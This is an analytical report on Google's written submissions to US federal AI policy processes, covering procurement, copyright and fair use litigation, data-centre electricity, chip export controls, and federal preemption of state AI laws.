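# Google's Submissions to United States Federal AI Policy Processes

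## What Google files with federal agencies and what a comment can do

Federal agencies in the United States often ask the public for written comments before they set policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Google answers many of these requests through its Global Affairs organisation, which deals with governments. In these public filings, it states what it wants on issues such as copyright, state law, the testing of powerful models and how agencies buy software. The fullest is a 12-page response of 13 March 2025 to the Trump administration, which was then preparing its AI Action Plan, a statement of White House priorities for AI.

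### Requests, rules and reasons to reply

An agency opens the process with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice, called a request for information (RFI) or request for comment (RFC), usually contains background, a list of questions and a deadline. Anyone may reply, and most agencies post the replies publicly on regulations.gov. The request binds nobody, and the agency largely decides what happens next. It may write a report, issue guidance, draft a rule or drop the subject.

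For a proposed rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish its draft, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final text, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). A court may strike down the rule if the agency ignores a serious objection, but the agency faces no such risk if it ignores a serious answer to an RFI.

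When the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and rules, asked for comments on a draft memorandum about AI regulation, Google (2020) urged that public participation begin "at the earliest stages of the rulemaking" and continue after the notice appears. One reason to comment early is that definitions are still loose before a draft exists and no official has had to defend them, while a company that waits for the proposed rule has to argue against existing text.

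An early comment can also be useful in a later docket. In 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, asked how to build a framework for managing AI risk. Google (2021) pointed NIST to several existing frameworks, including the final version of the OMB memorandum it had commented on the year before. A comment can also reach people outside the agency. Google summarised its 2025 submission on the company blog, where journalists and congressional staff could find it without opening a docket. Compared with these benefits, a twelve-page comment costs a company of Google's size very little.

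Google's main AI filings since 2020 are these:

| Date | Agency | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2020 | OMB | Draft memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI applications |
| 30 August 2021 | NIST | RFI for a voluntary AI risk management framework |
| June 2023 | National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | RFC on AI accountability |
| 27 March 2024 | NTIA | RFC on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download |
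| 13 March 2025 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and National Science Foundation | RFI for the AI Action Plan |

### How Google built the 2025 submission

In 2021 Google went through NIST's questions one by one. In 2025 OSTP instead asked an open-ended question about which "priority actions" belonged in the AI Action Plan, as the law firm Mintz noted in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), so Google chose the order of topics itself. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has three parts of very unequal length.

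"Invest in AI" takes up nearly half the document. It covers electricity, export controls, research funding and a federal legal framework. Under the legal framework, Google includes preemption of state law, access to training data, sector-by-sector regulation, and measures to train workers and recruit specialists from abroad. For research, it wants faster grants, cheaper access to computing power for scientists, prize competitions and closer work with the national laboratories. It also wants the government to release more of its datasets, which it says can help train commercial AI models.

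The second part, under two pages, is about the government as a buyer of AI. The third is about promoting American approaches abroad, and covers technical standards, security testing of the most capable models, and foreign trade barriers. Its title is a little misleading, because it also gives Google's views on who should be responsible for harm, mandatory disclosure, and labelling AI-generated content, which matter at least as much for American law as for other countries' laws.

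Google tailored its comment to its audience, quoting Vice President Vance on the need to "catch lightning in a bottle" and complaining that AI policymaking has for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks".

### Google as a seller to the government

The procurement requests are the part of the submission most closely tied to Google's own sales. Google sells cloud computing and AI models to agencies, competing with suppliers that entered the market earlier. It begins by complaining that agencies depend on "insecure legacy vendors" and that a supplier that wants to replace them has to get through a "labyrinth" of accreditation and purchasing rules.

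As part of the remedy, Google wants agencies to adopt AI from several vendors whose systems work together. It wants national-security users in particular to keep several clouds and models and match them to the task. To make data easy to move between clouds, it asks policymakers to mandate open, non-proprietary data standards and programming interfaces in every government cloud deployment, and to consider mandating interoperability "throughout the entire technical stack". It also asks for action against anticompetitive licensing and bundling, the practice of selling one product as part of a package with others. With bundling, an agency that already depends on a company's office software may get that company's cloud or AI tools at little extra cost, and so have little reason to consider a rival's.

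Google's other recommendations are mostly meant to speed up government purchasing. A cloud service generally needs a security authorisation before an agency can use it, often through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the government's common review for cloud services. Google wants agencies to be required to reuse existing authorisations. It also wants them to recognise one another's approvals and industry-approved certifications, and to rely on automated, continuous monitoring. It suggests that OSTP and OMB issue guidance to make FedRAMP faster, especially for AI services. It wants contracts to look more like commercial ones and documents to be machine-readable. It also says agencies should not add special compliance requirements "just because a system includes AI components", and that any guidelines of their own should address risks specific to how they intend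 to use the system.

On security, Google also asked for investment in threat detection, more sharing of threat information with industry, joint research on protecting data centres and chips, and pilots that build on the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency. Google otherwise asked for fewer checks in this document, but it recommended keeping the existing safeguards for AI in national security, including restrictions on use, minimum practices for high-impact systems and an inventory of the systems agencies run.

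The case for using several vendors is reasonable, since a customer that cannot leave its supplier has little power to negotiate on price and is exposed to all of the supplier's security failures. But Google offers little evidence for it. The only footnote in the procurement part cites a 2024 OMB memorandum from the Biden administration that favours multi-vendor systems. Google gives no source for its claim that many legacy technologies pose an unacceptable security risk and "cost more for the taxpayer". It names no legacy vendor, though Microsoft is the obvious candidate.

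Google also asks for mandates here, although elsewhere in the filing it wants government to intervene in AI "only where demonstrably necessary". It could reply that a customer who sets terms for its own purchases is not regulating anybody. That reply is reasonable for data standards in a contract, but less convincing for licensing practices, which are a matter for competition law whoever the customer is. A neutral rule against bundling would also apply to Google, since it sells office software, cloud capacity and AI models itself. If agencies reuse authorisations, any flaw the first agency overlooks will affect every agency that relies on its approval, and continuous monitoring will catch only some of these flaws.

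### The 2026 contract clause

The government took the opposite approach to AI-specific purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only AI models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that much of the government buys through, published a draft clause for AI systems. According to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), GSA used the comment process for updates to its standing supply contracts instead of traditional rulemaking. The status of a second draft, in June, was unclear. The press called it a proposed rule, while ACT (2026), a technology trade association, answered it as a request for comments on a draft.

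The revised GSA AI clause drew more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026, FedScoop) names Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft among the commenters. It mentions Google only as one of more than 230 companies behind a July letter that defended open-weight models and that Nvidia cited in its comment. So there is no known Google comment on the clause itself, although one may exist.

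Commenting seems to have worked for some of those who did it. In late September GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect without a finished rulemaking. Will (2026) lists the changes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" was mostly gone. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on the data and not on who made the model, and GSA now applied the clause to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed three questions for deciding which government data need protection, and the new definition uses nearly the same ones, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’*. GSA did not grant Palantir's request to withdraw the whole rule.

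The resemblance doesn't prove influence, but evidence of influence is rarely much stronger. The draft can be compared with the final text, the comments addressed particular sentences, and GSA needs vendors who are willing to sign. Usually none of these conditions applies to an RFI.

### Whether comments change policy

Most research on the effect of comments concerns proposed rules, and scholars disagree even about those. Tran and colleagues' literature review describes early studies that found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, and later work by Yackee and colleagues that found it did. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two thirds of the time. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. If that is right,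 agencies should cite comments less when courts won't review their decision, as after an RFI, and a lack of citations there is little evidence for or against influence.

Tran and colleagues also studied 2,664 comments in 40 federal AI dockets. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and governments had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. If companies do sway agencies, they don't do it by citing more sources than other commenters do. Google's procurement pages have only one footnote, which fits this pattern.

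Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, examined NTIA's 2024 consultation on open-weight models, to which Google responded. She listed everyone who replied and sorted them by how they described themselves. She also asked how NTIA had publicised the request, what background it had given people, and whether its final report showed any use of the replies. She placed the consultation on a standard scale of public participation, which runs from informing people to letting them decide.

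She counted 326 distinct comments. Individuals wrote 241 of them, including 81 anonymous ones, and firms wrote 30. NTIA had asked 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most people answered one or two. The only sign she found that officials had learned from the comments was a speech NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, gave six days before the deadline. He said the agency had already learned to ask what risk open weights add to existing risks, and to treat openness as a matter of degree. She said NTIA's July 2024 report barely referred to the comments. When she tried to ask the staff why, they agreed to a discussion and then cancelled it. She concluded that NTIA had informed and consulted the public but done little more.

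The study is good evidence of whether NTIA acknowledged comments, but weaker evidence of whether they influenced it. Aaronson says she focused more on the process than on the content of the comments. Most respondents favoured open models, and NTIA's report found many benefits in them. The comments may have contributed to that finding, or NTIA may already have been leaning that way, and counting acknowledgements cannot show which. NTIA does not seem unusual in responding little to comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared its consultation with one in Australia, which drew 510 submissions, and one in Colombia, which drew 73, and found that none of the three governments responded much to what it heard.

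The Action Plan request drew far more replies. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* gives the official count of 10,068, after the federal research-coordination office that handled the responses removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions. Press accounts sometimes give 10,067. Mintz reported a lower figure, 8,755, which dates from before the comments were published. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* reports that the Federal Register showed more than 8,700 on 18 March 2025, three days after the deadline, all still awaiting review.

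*AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the finished plan with the 755 or so comments that came from organisations. The plan included three common requests: AI education and training, energy for data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. It omitted three others: a federal privacy law, guardrails for high-risk uses, and guidance on copyright, an issue that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented had raised. The campaign against "woke AI", which only a few organisations had prioritised, became a leading theme. The plan has no legal force, but the three executive orders the White House issued alongside it bind agencies, and one of them led to GSA's clause.

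By this measure Google did well on energy and badly on copyright and privacy, but the matches are weak evidence that its comment influenced the plan. The president had ordered a plan for American AI dominance on 23 January 2025, two weeks before OSTP asked for comments, so the administration already favoured the lighter rules Google wanted. Many other companies wanted them too. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 responses closely, including Google's, and found that the industry broadly favoured American leadership and light regulation. Even borrowed wording would be hard to trace, because Google gave the government permission, in the last footnote of its submission, to reuse the text in the plan without attribution.

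## Training data, electricity and chip exports

Google's most practical requests in 2025 were for data to train models on, electricity to run them, and freedom to put American chips in data centres abroad. The Trump administration soon acted on electricity and chips, but it mostly left the question of training data to the courts, where judges have disagreed.

### The argument for copying without permission

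To train a model, a developer copies an enormous number of works and runs them through it. The US doctrine of fair use allows some copying without the owner's permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on its market. The first factor favors uses with a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative.

Other countries have copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which let people copy works to analyse them by computer. The European Union's 2019 exception lets owners opt out unless the copying is for scientific research, and Japan's is broader. The United States has no such exception, so American developers depend on fair use. Sag (2025) argued in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that the plan should explicitly affirm fair use for training.

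In its submission's only paragraph on copyright, Google asks the government to preserve access to public data for what it calls "fair learning". It argues that models need this material, that negotiations with data holders are "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy", and that training on the material does not significantly affect rightsholders. The first claim is hard to dispute for today's large models. Google offers no evidence for the other two, although its paragraph on patents has five footnotes.

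Google had made the legal argument at greater length in its October 2023 comments to the Copyright Office on AI. It compared training to reading a book and learning the facts and ideas in it, and said training would raise no copyright question if it could be done without making copies. According to The Decoder, Google also argued for a flexible reading of fair use and warned against premature legislation. The Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents rightsholders, replied to the AI companies that a transformative purpose does not settle whether a use is fair, and that the Supreme Court had confirmed this in *Warhol* earlier that year.

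Comparing training with reading supports Google's argument on the first fair use factor but gives it little support on the fourth. A model trained on a thousand novels can produce new ones as fast as people ask for them, while a person who has read the same novels can write perhaps one a year.

### Whether rightsholders lose anything

In June 2025, two federal judges in California considered whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use, in lawsuits by book authors against Anthropic and Meta. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. He rejected the complaint that a trained model would compete with authors, likening it to a complaint about competition from schoolchildren who learn to write well.

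Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had barely argued that its model would flood the market with competing books. He suggested that authors would often win with better evidence. Lee (2025), a law professor who testified to the Senate the next month, agreed with both judges that training is highly transformative, though the two judges disagreed about market harm.

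Chhabria's theory, market dilution, seriously threatens Google's third premise because it applies even if a model never reproduces anyone's text. No court had decided a case on this theory before, but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), which lists Google's Action Plan submission among the filings on copyright, had taken a similar view a month earlier.

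Rightsholders may also lose licence fees. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count these, and Chhabria thought the reasoning circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles the owner to charge one. Judge Stephanos Bibas had taken the opposite view in February 2025, in Thomson Reuters's suit against the start-up ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on material derived from the headnotes, or short summaries of points of law, in Thomson Reuters's legal research service, Westlaw. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, Bibas found that ROSS threatened both Westlaw's business and its chance to license data. He counted the third factor in ROSS's favour because the tool did not show users any headnotes.

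The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed his decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS had asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters had refused to sell one to a competitor. The case supports Google's complaint about negotiations, though ROSS still lost despite the refusal.

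The ruling is a poor guide to how a court would treat Google's models. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that ROSS's tool was not generative, that legal summaries involve relatively little creativity, and that the two products competed more directly than those in the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges themselves stressed that the tool was not generative, and that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

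Google's search business may face more legal risk than its chatbot. Publishers complain that Google uses their pages to write the AI summaries in its search results, and that readers then don't visit the pages. A summary that answers the reader's question competes with the page it came from, even if training the model was fair use.

### Opt-outs, paid deals and the government's brief

By June 2026 Google's position had become more favorable to rightsholders. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a Google white paper outside any agency docket, still defends training on public web data as fair use, comparing it to an art student walking through a gallery. But Google now adds that responsible developers should let website owners keep their content out of model development. Owners can do this with a line in robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to automated visitors.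 Google's version of this control is called Google-Extended.

Google also says it pays for specialised, non-public content and is testing partnerships with websites whose pages help keep its AI answers current and accurate. Google wants copyright owners to report model outputs that copy their works and have them taken down. It opposes automatic filters that would try to judge whether an output is "too similar" to an earlier work.

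The opt-out helps only people who control the website where a work appears. A novelist can't use it to exclude a copy that someone else has posted, and it doesn't remove a work from a model already trained on it. When Google introduced the control in 2023, it did not cover AI answers in search, so a publisher that wanted to stay out of those answers also had to limit how it appeared in ordinary results.

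The paid deals are slightly awkward for Google's 2025 argument. Google can consistently say that it pays for access to material it could not otherwise get, and that it needs no permission to learn from public pages. That distinction doesn't quite fit Reddit, whose posts anyone can read. Google agreed to pay Reddit in early 2024, reportedly about $60 million a year. Fast and reliable delivery is worth something, so the deal proves little about what the law requires. But it suggests that negotiation is practical when one company controls a lot of material. Google's complaint about negotiation is much stronger for the millions of small sites that nobody could bargain with one by one.

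The Action Plan did not address copyright, though it called for more and better scientific datasets. When President Trump launched the plan in July 2025, he said AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. In March 2026 the White House wrote in its legislative recommendations that training on copyrighted material does not in itself break copyright law. It suggested that Congress consider ways for rightsholders to license collectively, without deciding when anyone needs a licence.

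On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department took the same position in the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), the brief appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases and has only advisory weight.

In the brief that The Intercept published as *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the department mainly argues that judges should treat training and output as separate uses. It says that training reveals nothing to the public, so it cannot replace the original work in the market, and that if an output copies a work, a court can deal with that output. The department relies on Alsup's ruling and on two earlier cases that Google won, one about scanning library books and the other about reusing Oracle's programming interfaces.

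The department argues against market dilution with the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. It says that under Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway something every time she published. The example has the same weakness as Google's comparison with reading, because Didion could not write enough to flood the market.

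The department also warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees. Google is one of those companies. A duty to license would cost Google money but might hurt its smaller rivals more.

### Privacy and patents

Google also asked for privacy laws that exempt publicly available information, and for a federal framework that treats public and anonymous data differently from data that identify a person. Without such an exemption, copying a web page might be legal under copyright law but still break a privacy law. The main objection is that public facts can be harmful when combined. For example, a person's home address, workplace and regular running route may each be easy to find, but a stalker who has all three could predict where that person will be.

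The Action Plan also omitted privacy law, and in 2026 Google did not repeat its request for an exemption. Google instead recommended privacy-enhancing technologies and more work on "contextual integrity", the idea that people should handle information according to the setting it came from. Scholars have used that idea to explain why people can have a privacy interest even in public information, so it is hard to reconcile with a general exemption.

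Google wants easier access to inter partes review, in which the Patent Office reconsiders a patent it has granted. A challenger must show a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one of the patent's claims. Under *Fintiv*, a 2020 decision, the office can reject even a strong challenge if a court will soon try the same patent. Google wants the office to stop rejecting good challenges on such grounds, and warns that foreign owners could use patents granted by mistake to block American AI companies. It cites a study that put the error rate for software-related patents at nearly 40%, but the study dates from 2013, a year before the Supreme Court made many software patents easier to invalidate.

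Patent owners reply that large companies use these reviews to wear down small inventors, who have to defend the same patent twice. The Patent Office has moved towards the owners' position. Two weeks before Google's submission, it withdrew a 2022 memorandum that had limited *Fintiv* denials, and in October 2025 it proposed rules that would restrict reviews further.

### Electricity

In 2025 Google called a possible lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term. A company can often build a data centre in two or three years, while a long transmission line can take ten, partly because each state it crosses may have to approve it. Google therefore asked for faster permits, more transmission lines and stronger connections between regional grids.

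Google also wanted federal and state help to reduce the risk of investing in new kinds of power generation and in equipment that gets more out of existing lines. It said utilities should have incentives to use their infrastructure more efficiently. Many US utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have less reason to make better use of what they already own.

Google says the computing needed for training has historically doubled every six months, which means fourfold growth in one year and about a thousandfold in five. Demand for power grows more slowly, because newer chips do more calculations per watt and developers can spread a training run over more months. The doubling rate explains why Google is worried about demand, but grid planners could not use it to decide how many power stations to build.

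Google also cites a March 2024 projection by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts (GW) worldwide from 2024 to 2026. The International Energy Agency's April 2025 projection was more cautious. It estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use about 945 in 2030. The extra 530 terawatt-hours a year are equivalent to a constant draw of about 60 GW, so demand would grow by about 10 GW a year, compared with about 20 GW in the projection Google cited.

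The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SemiAnalysis projected how much power AI data centres need to have available, and most data centres don't draw their maximum all the time. If they averaged 60% of it, growth from AI alone would still be 12 GW a year. The projection Google picked was high but not absurd.

Google did not address in 2025 who would pay for faster construction. Suppose a utility has fixed grid costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents of fixed costs per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the grid needs no upgrade, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 8.3 cents for all customers. If serving the data centre adds $300 million a year and the utility spreads this over all its customers, the figure rises to about 10.8 cents, and households pay part of the cost of serving the data centre.

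In its white paper, Google accepts that data centres should pay for the energy and infrastructure they need rather than pass the costs to others. It has signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 and supports making the pledge's provisions federal law. It still argues that data centres can lower household rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs. In the example, rates fall if the data centre pays the whole $300 million and also contributes to the original $1 billion. Households can lose that benefit if the company leaves before the utility has finished paying for the new lines. Google seems to recognise this risk, since it says long-term energy commitments should have safeguards for local residents.

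Google also says that over more than a decade it has signed contracts to add nearly 35 GW to the world's grids, enough for over 28 million American homes. An average American home uses about 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, so the number of homes is right only if all 35 GW run at full power day and night. Google has bought power for years from wind and solar farms, which on average produce much less than their full capacity.

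The Action Plan gave Google much of what it had asked for on electricity. The plan recommended exempting more data-centre projects from full environmental review, opening federal land to them, and using existing transmission lines more fully. One of the accompanying executive orders began the permitting changes. The plan emphasised keeping existing power stations open and using sources that can run on demand more than Google had. Google did not mention clean energy in the energy part of its 2025 submission, but it wrote in 2026 that the country's energy system should become "cleaner".

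An executive order cannot override a state that refuses to approve a transmission line. The House of Representatives passed a permitting bill in December 2025, but Google was still asking for comprehensive federal legislation in June 2026.

### Chip exports

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last week in office. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, and it divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off from the chips. Most other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, could import only a limited amount of computing power unless the buyer had special approval. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful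 closed models.

An American cloud company could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, subject to quotas. It had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and at least three quarters in the United States and the 18 allies together. It could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A company with the equivalent of a million top chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed at most 70,000 in India.

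Google supported export controls in principle but objected that the rule placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and might be counterproductive. It asked for more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, and suggested that the office use AI to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers. It also wanted faster licensing and more work with other governments on enforcement.

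Google gave no figures for the burden and did not say whom it was comparing American providers with. A cloud company based in India or the Gulf would have faced tighter limits on American chips than Google did, so the rule partly protected American companies in those markets. The complaint makes more sense as a comparison with Chinese providers that use Chinese chips, since the quotas did not apply to them. But in 2025 China struggled to make enough advanced chips for itself.

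The rule's supporters wanted it to cover many countries because a Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to buy it through a third country or rent it there. If controls cover only China, enforcement depends on catching each smuggler or front company. Google proposed better enforcement, which would help against smuggling but do less about remote rental, because the chip never has to enter China.

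Google promised a more detailed analysis by the comment deadline of 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department said, much as Google had, that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. It added that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It is unclear whether Google filed its analysis, and after the announcement it had little reason to. Nvidia and other companies had also opposed the rule loudly, so Google's submission may have made no difference.

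The rescission left in place the chip controls of 2022 and 2023, which mainly restrict exports to China and to countries from which chips might reach it. On the day of the rescission, the department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export rules. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming denial.

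The Action Plan took up both parts of Google's request, calling for American companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software, and for stronger enforcement against smuggling. It went further than Google on enforcement, suggesting that officials explore building location checks into advanced chips.

The rescission removed the quotas for cloud companies but made exports somewhat less predictable. Under the Diffusion Rule, Google could have worked out in advance how many chips it could put in each country. Where exports now depend on individual licences and agreements between governments, it may have to negotiate before planning its data centres.

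## Federal and state law, and who answers for harm

In 2025 Google wanted the federal government to set the rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. It wanted the regulators that already oversee each industry to handle nearly everything else. It wanted responsibility for harm caused by an AI system to depend on which company controlled the step that went wrong.

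### The argument for overriding state laws

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts valid federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate something. Courts can also find preemption that Congress never spelled out, for instance when nobody could obey both the state law and the federal one.

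Google devoted a single paragraph to the preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, calling preemption "properly a federal prerogative". It said a unified national framework could focus on protecting national security, while a fragmented one would slow the development of AI. In its 2026 white paper, Google added that the federal government has access to intelligence that state legislatures mostly lack.

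The security argument supports a strong federal role, but not an exclusive one. States regulate drinking water and chemical plants, although both are possible targets of attack.

Google gave no evidence that state laws slow development. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it can often follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. California's frontier law, signed in September 2025, ordinarily gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours will normally meet both deadlines, so complying with both laws needn't cost twice as much as complying with one. The cost rises when states define an incident differently or impose conflicting requirements.

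If the strictest state sets the standard, California legislators make policy for Texans, who can't vote them out. The Supreme Court has allowed this in other industries. In 2023 it upheld a California law that regulates how pigs are housed if their pork is sold in the state, although nearly all of that pork comes from farms elsewhere. Congress could override such laws, which is why Google asked the administration to support a federal statute.

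### Frontier development and everyday uses

Google was vague about which state laws it wanted to displace. The summary of its filing mentions laws "on frontier AI development", while the body mentions laws that "affect" frontier models, which could cover far more. New York City, for example, requires employers to tell job applicants when they use certain automated hiring tools. If an employer's tool runs on Google's Gemini model, the city's rule arguably affects a frontier model, though it doesn't regulate how such models are developed.

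National security is a poor reason to displace a rule that requires employers to give notice. An employer can add a notice in New York without anyone retraining the model, and states have long regulated employment, insurance and medicine. Some laws, such as Colorado's AI Act of 2024, are harder to classify. That act dealt with important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, but it put duties on developers as well as on the companies using their systems.

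The main objection to preemption is that it can remove state rules before any federal rules exist. Google asked for a national framework, but the measures it proposed for frontier models in 2025 were largely voluntary evaluations, guidelines and industry standards. If Congress had followed the filing literally, it could have replaced developers' binding duty to report incidents in California with voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

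The white paper is more conciliatory. Google says it has supported state legislation requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, though it doesn't name the bills. It says the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. It also now proposes a national regulatory body for frontier models, which would fill much of the gap. The paper doesn't say whether states could still go further.

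OpenAI answered the Action Plan request on the same day as Google. Its head of global affairs proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies that worked with the federal government would get relief from state rules on frontier model security (Lehane, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that state laws risked "bogging down innovation" and put the number of AI bills then pending in state legislatures at more than 781. That number is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because most bills never pass and many of these concerned particular uses of AI.

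OpenAI's version gives companies a reason to cooperate, since those that stay out of the partnership remain subject to state law. Google's version would apply to every developer, whether or not it cooperated. But if the partnership requires little of its members, OpenAI's version leaves much the same gap.

### Preemption since 2025

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Action Plan, published later that month, didn't call for general preemption. It said federal AI money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules, but the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

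Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the administration then moved more aggressively against state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

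None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state AI laws. EPIC is right about the president, who can send lawyers to court but can't repeal a state's law by order. An agency can sometimes preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress.

Pressure can still change a law before a judge rules on it. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. The frontier laws in California and New York are still law.

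The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

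The bill as introduced would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, set terms for their own purchases, and regulate deployers and users. This preemption is close to the narrow reading of Google's 2025 request. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws of the kind Google says it has supported.

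In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, Broadband Breakfast reports. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This answers the objection about a gap, but Google would still face much of the patchwork it complained about. The proposal could also lead to lawsuits over which law is more protective. If a federal law required a detailed report after 15 days and a state law required a brief one after three, a court might have trouble deciding.

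Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard is possible.

### Existing regulators or a new one

In June 2023, Google recommended a "hub-and-spoke" model of regulation in response to NTIA's question about how to hold AI developers accountable. The hub would be a central technical agency such as NIST, which would develop common methods and advise the spokes, the existing regulators of each sector. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would judge a diagnostic tool and bank regulators would judge a lending model, both drawing on NIST's advice about testing.

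Google contrasted this approach with a "Department of AI". According to Competition Policy International, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told the *Washington Post* that AI would affect so many sectors that each needed regulators who understood that sector. A specialist in neural networks may not know how often doctors override an alarm, or how lenders hide discrimination, which a bank examiner already knows.

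By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away (Wheeler, 2023). In its comment to NTIA, OpenAI more tentatively suggested that future foundation models with significant risks might need registration and licensing, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. Microsoft also supported licensing.

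The companies disagreed partly about where the danger arises. If it comes mainly from where people use a model, a licensing agency would be checking the wrong thing. But a regulator that oversees only banks or hospitals would act too late if a model can help a stranger mount a serious cyberattack on the day of its release.

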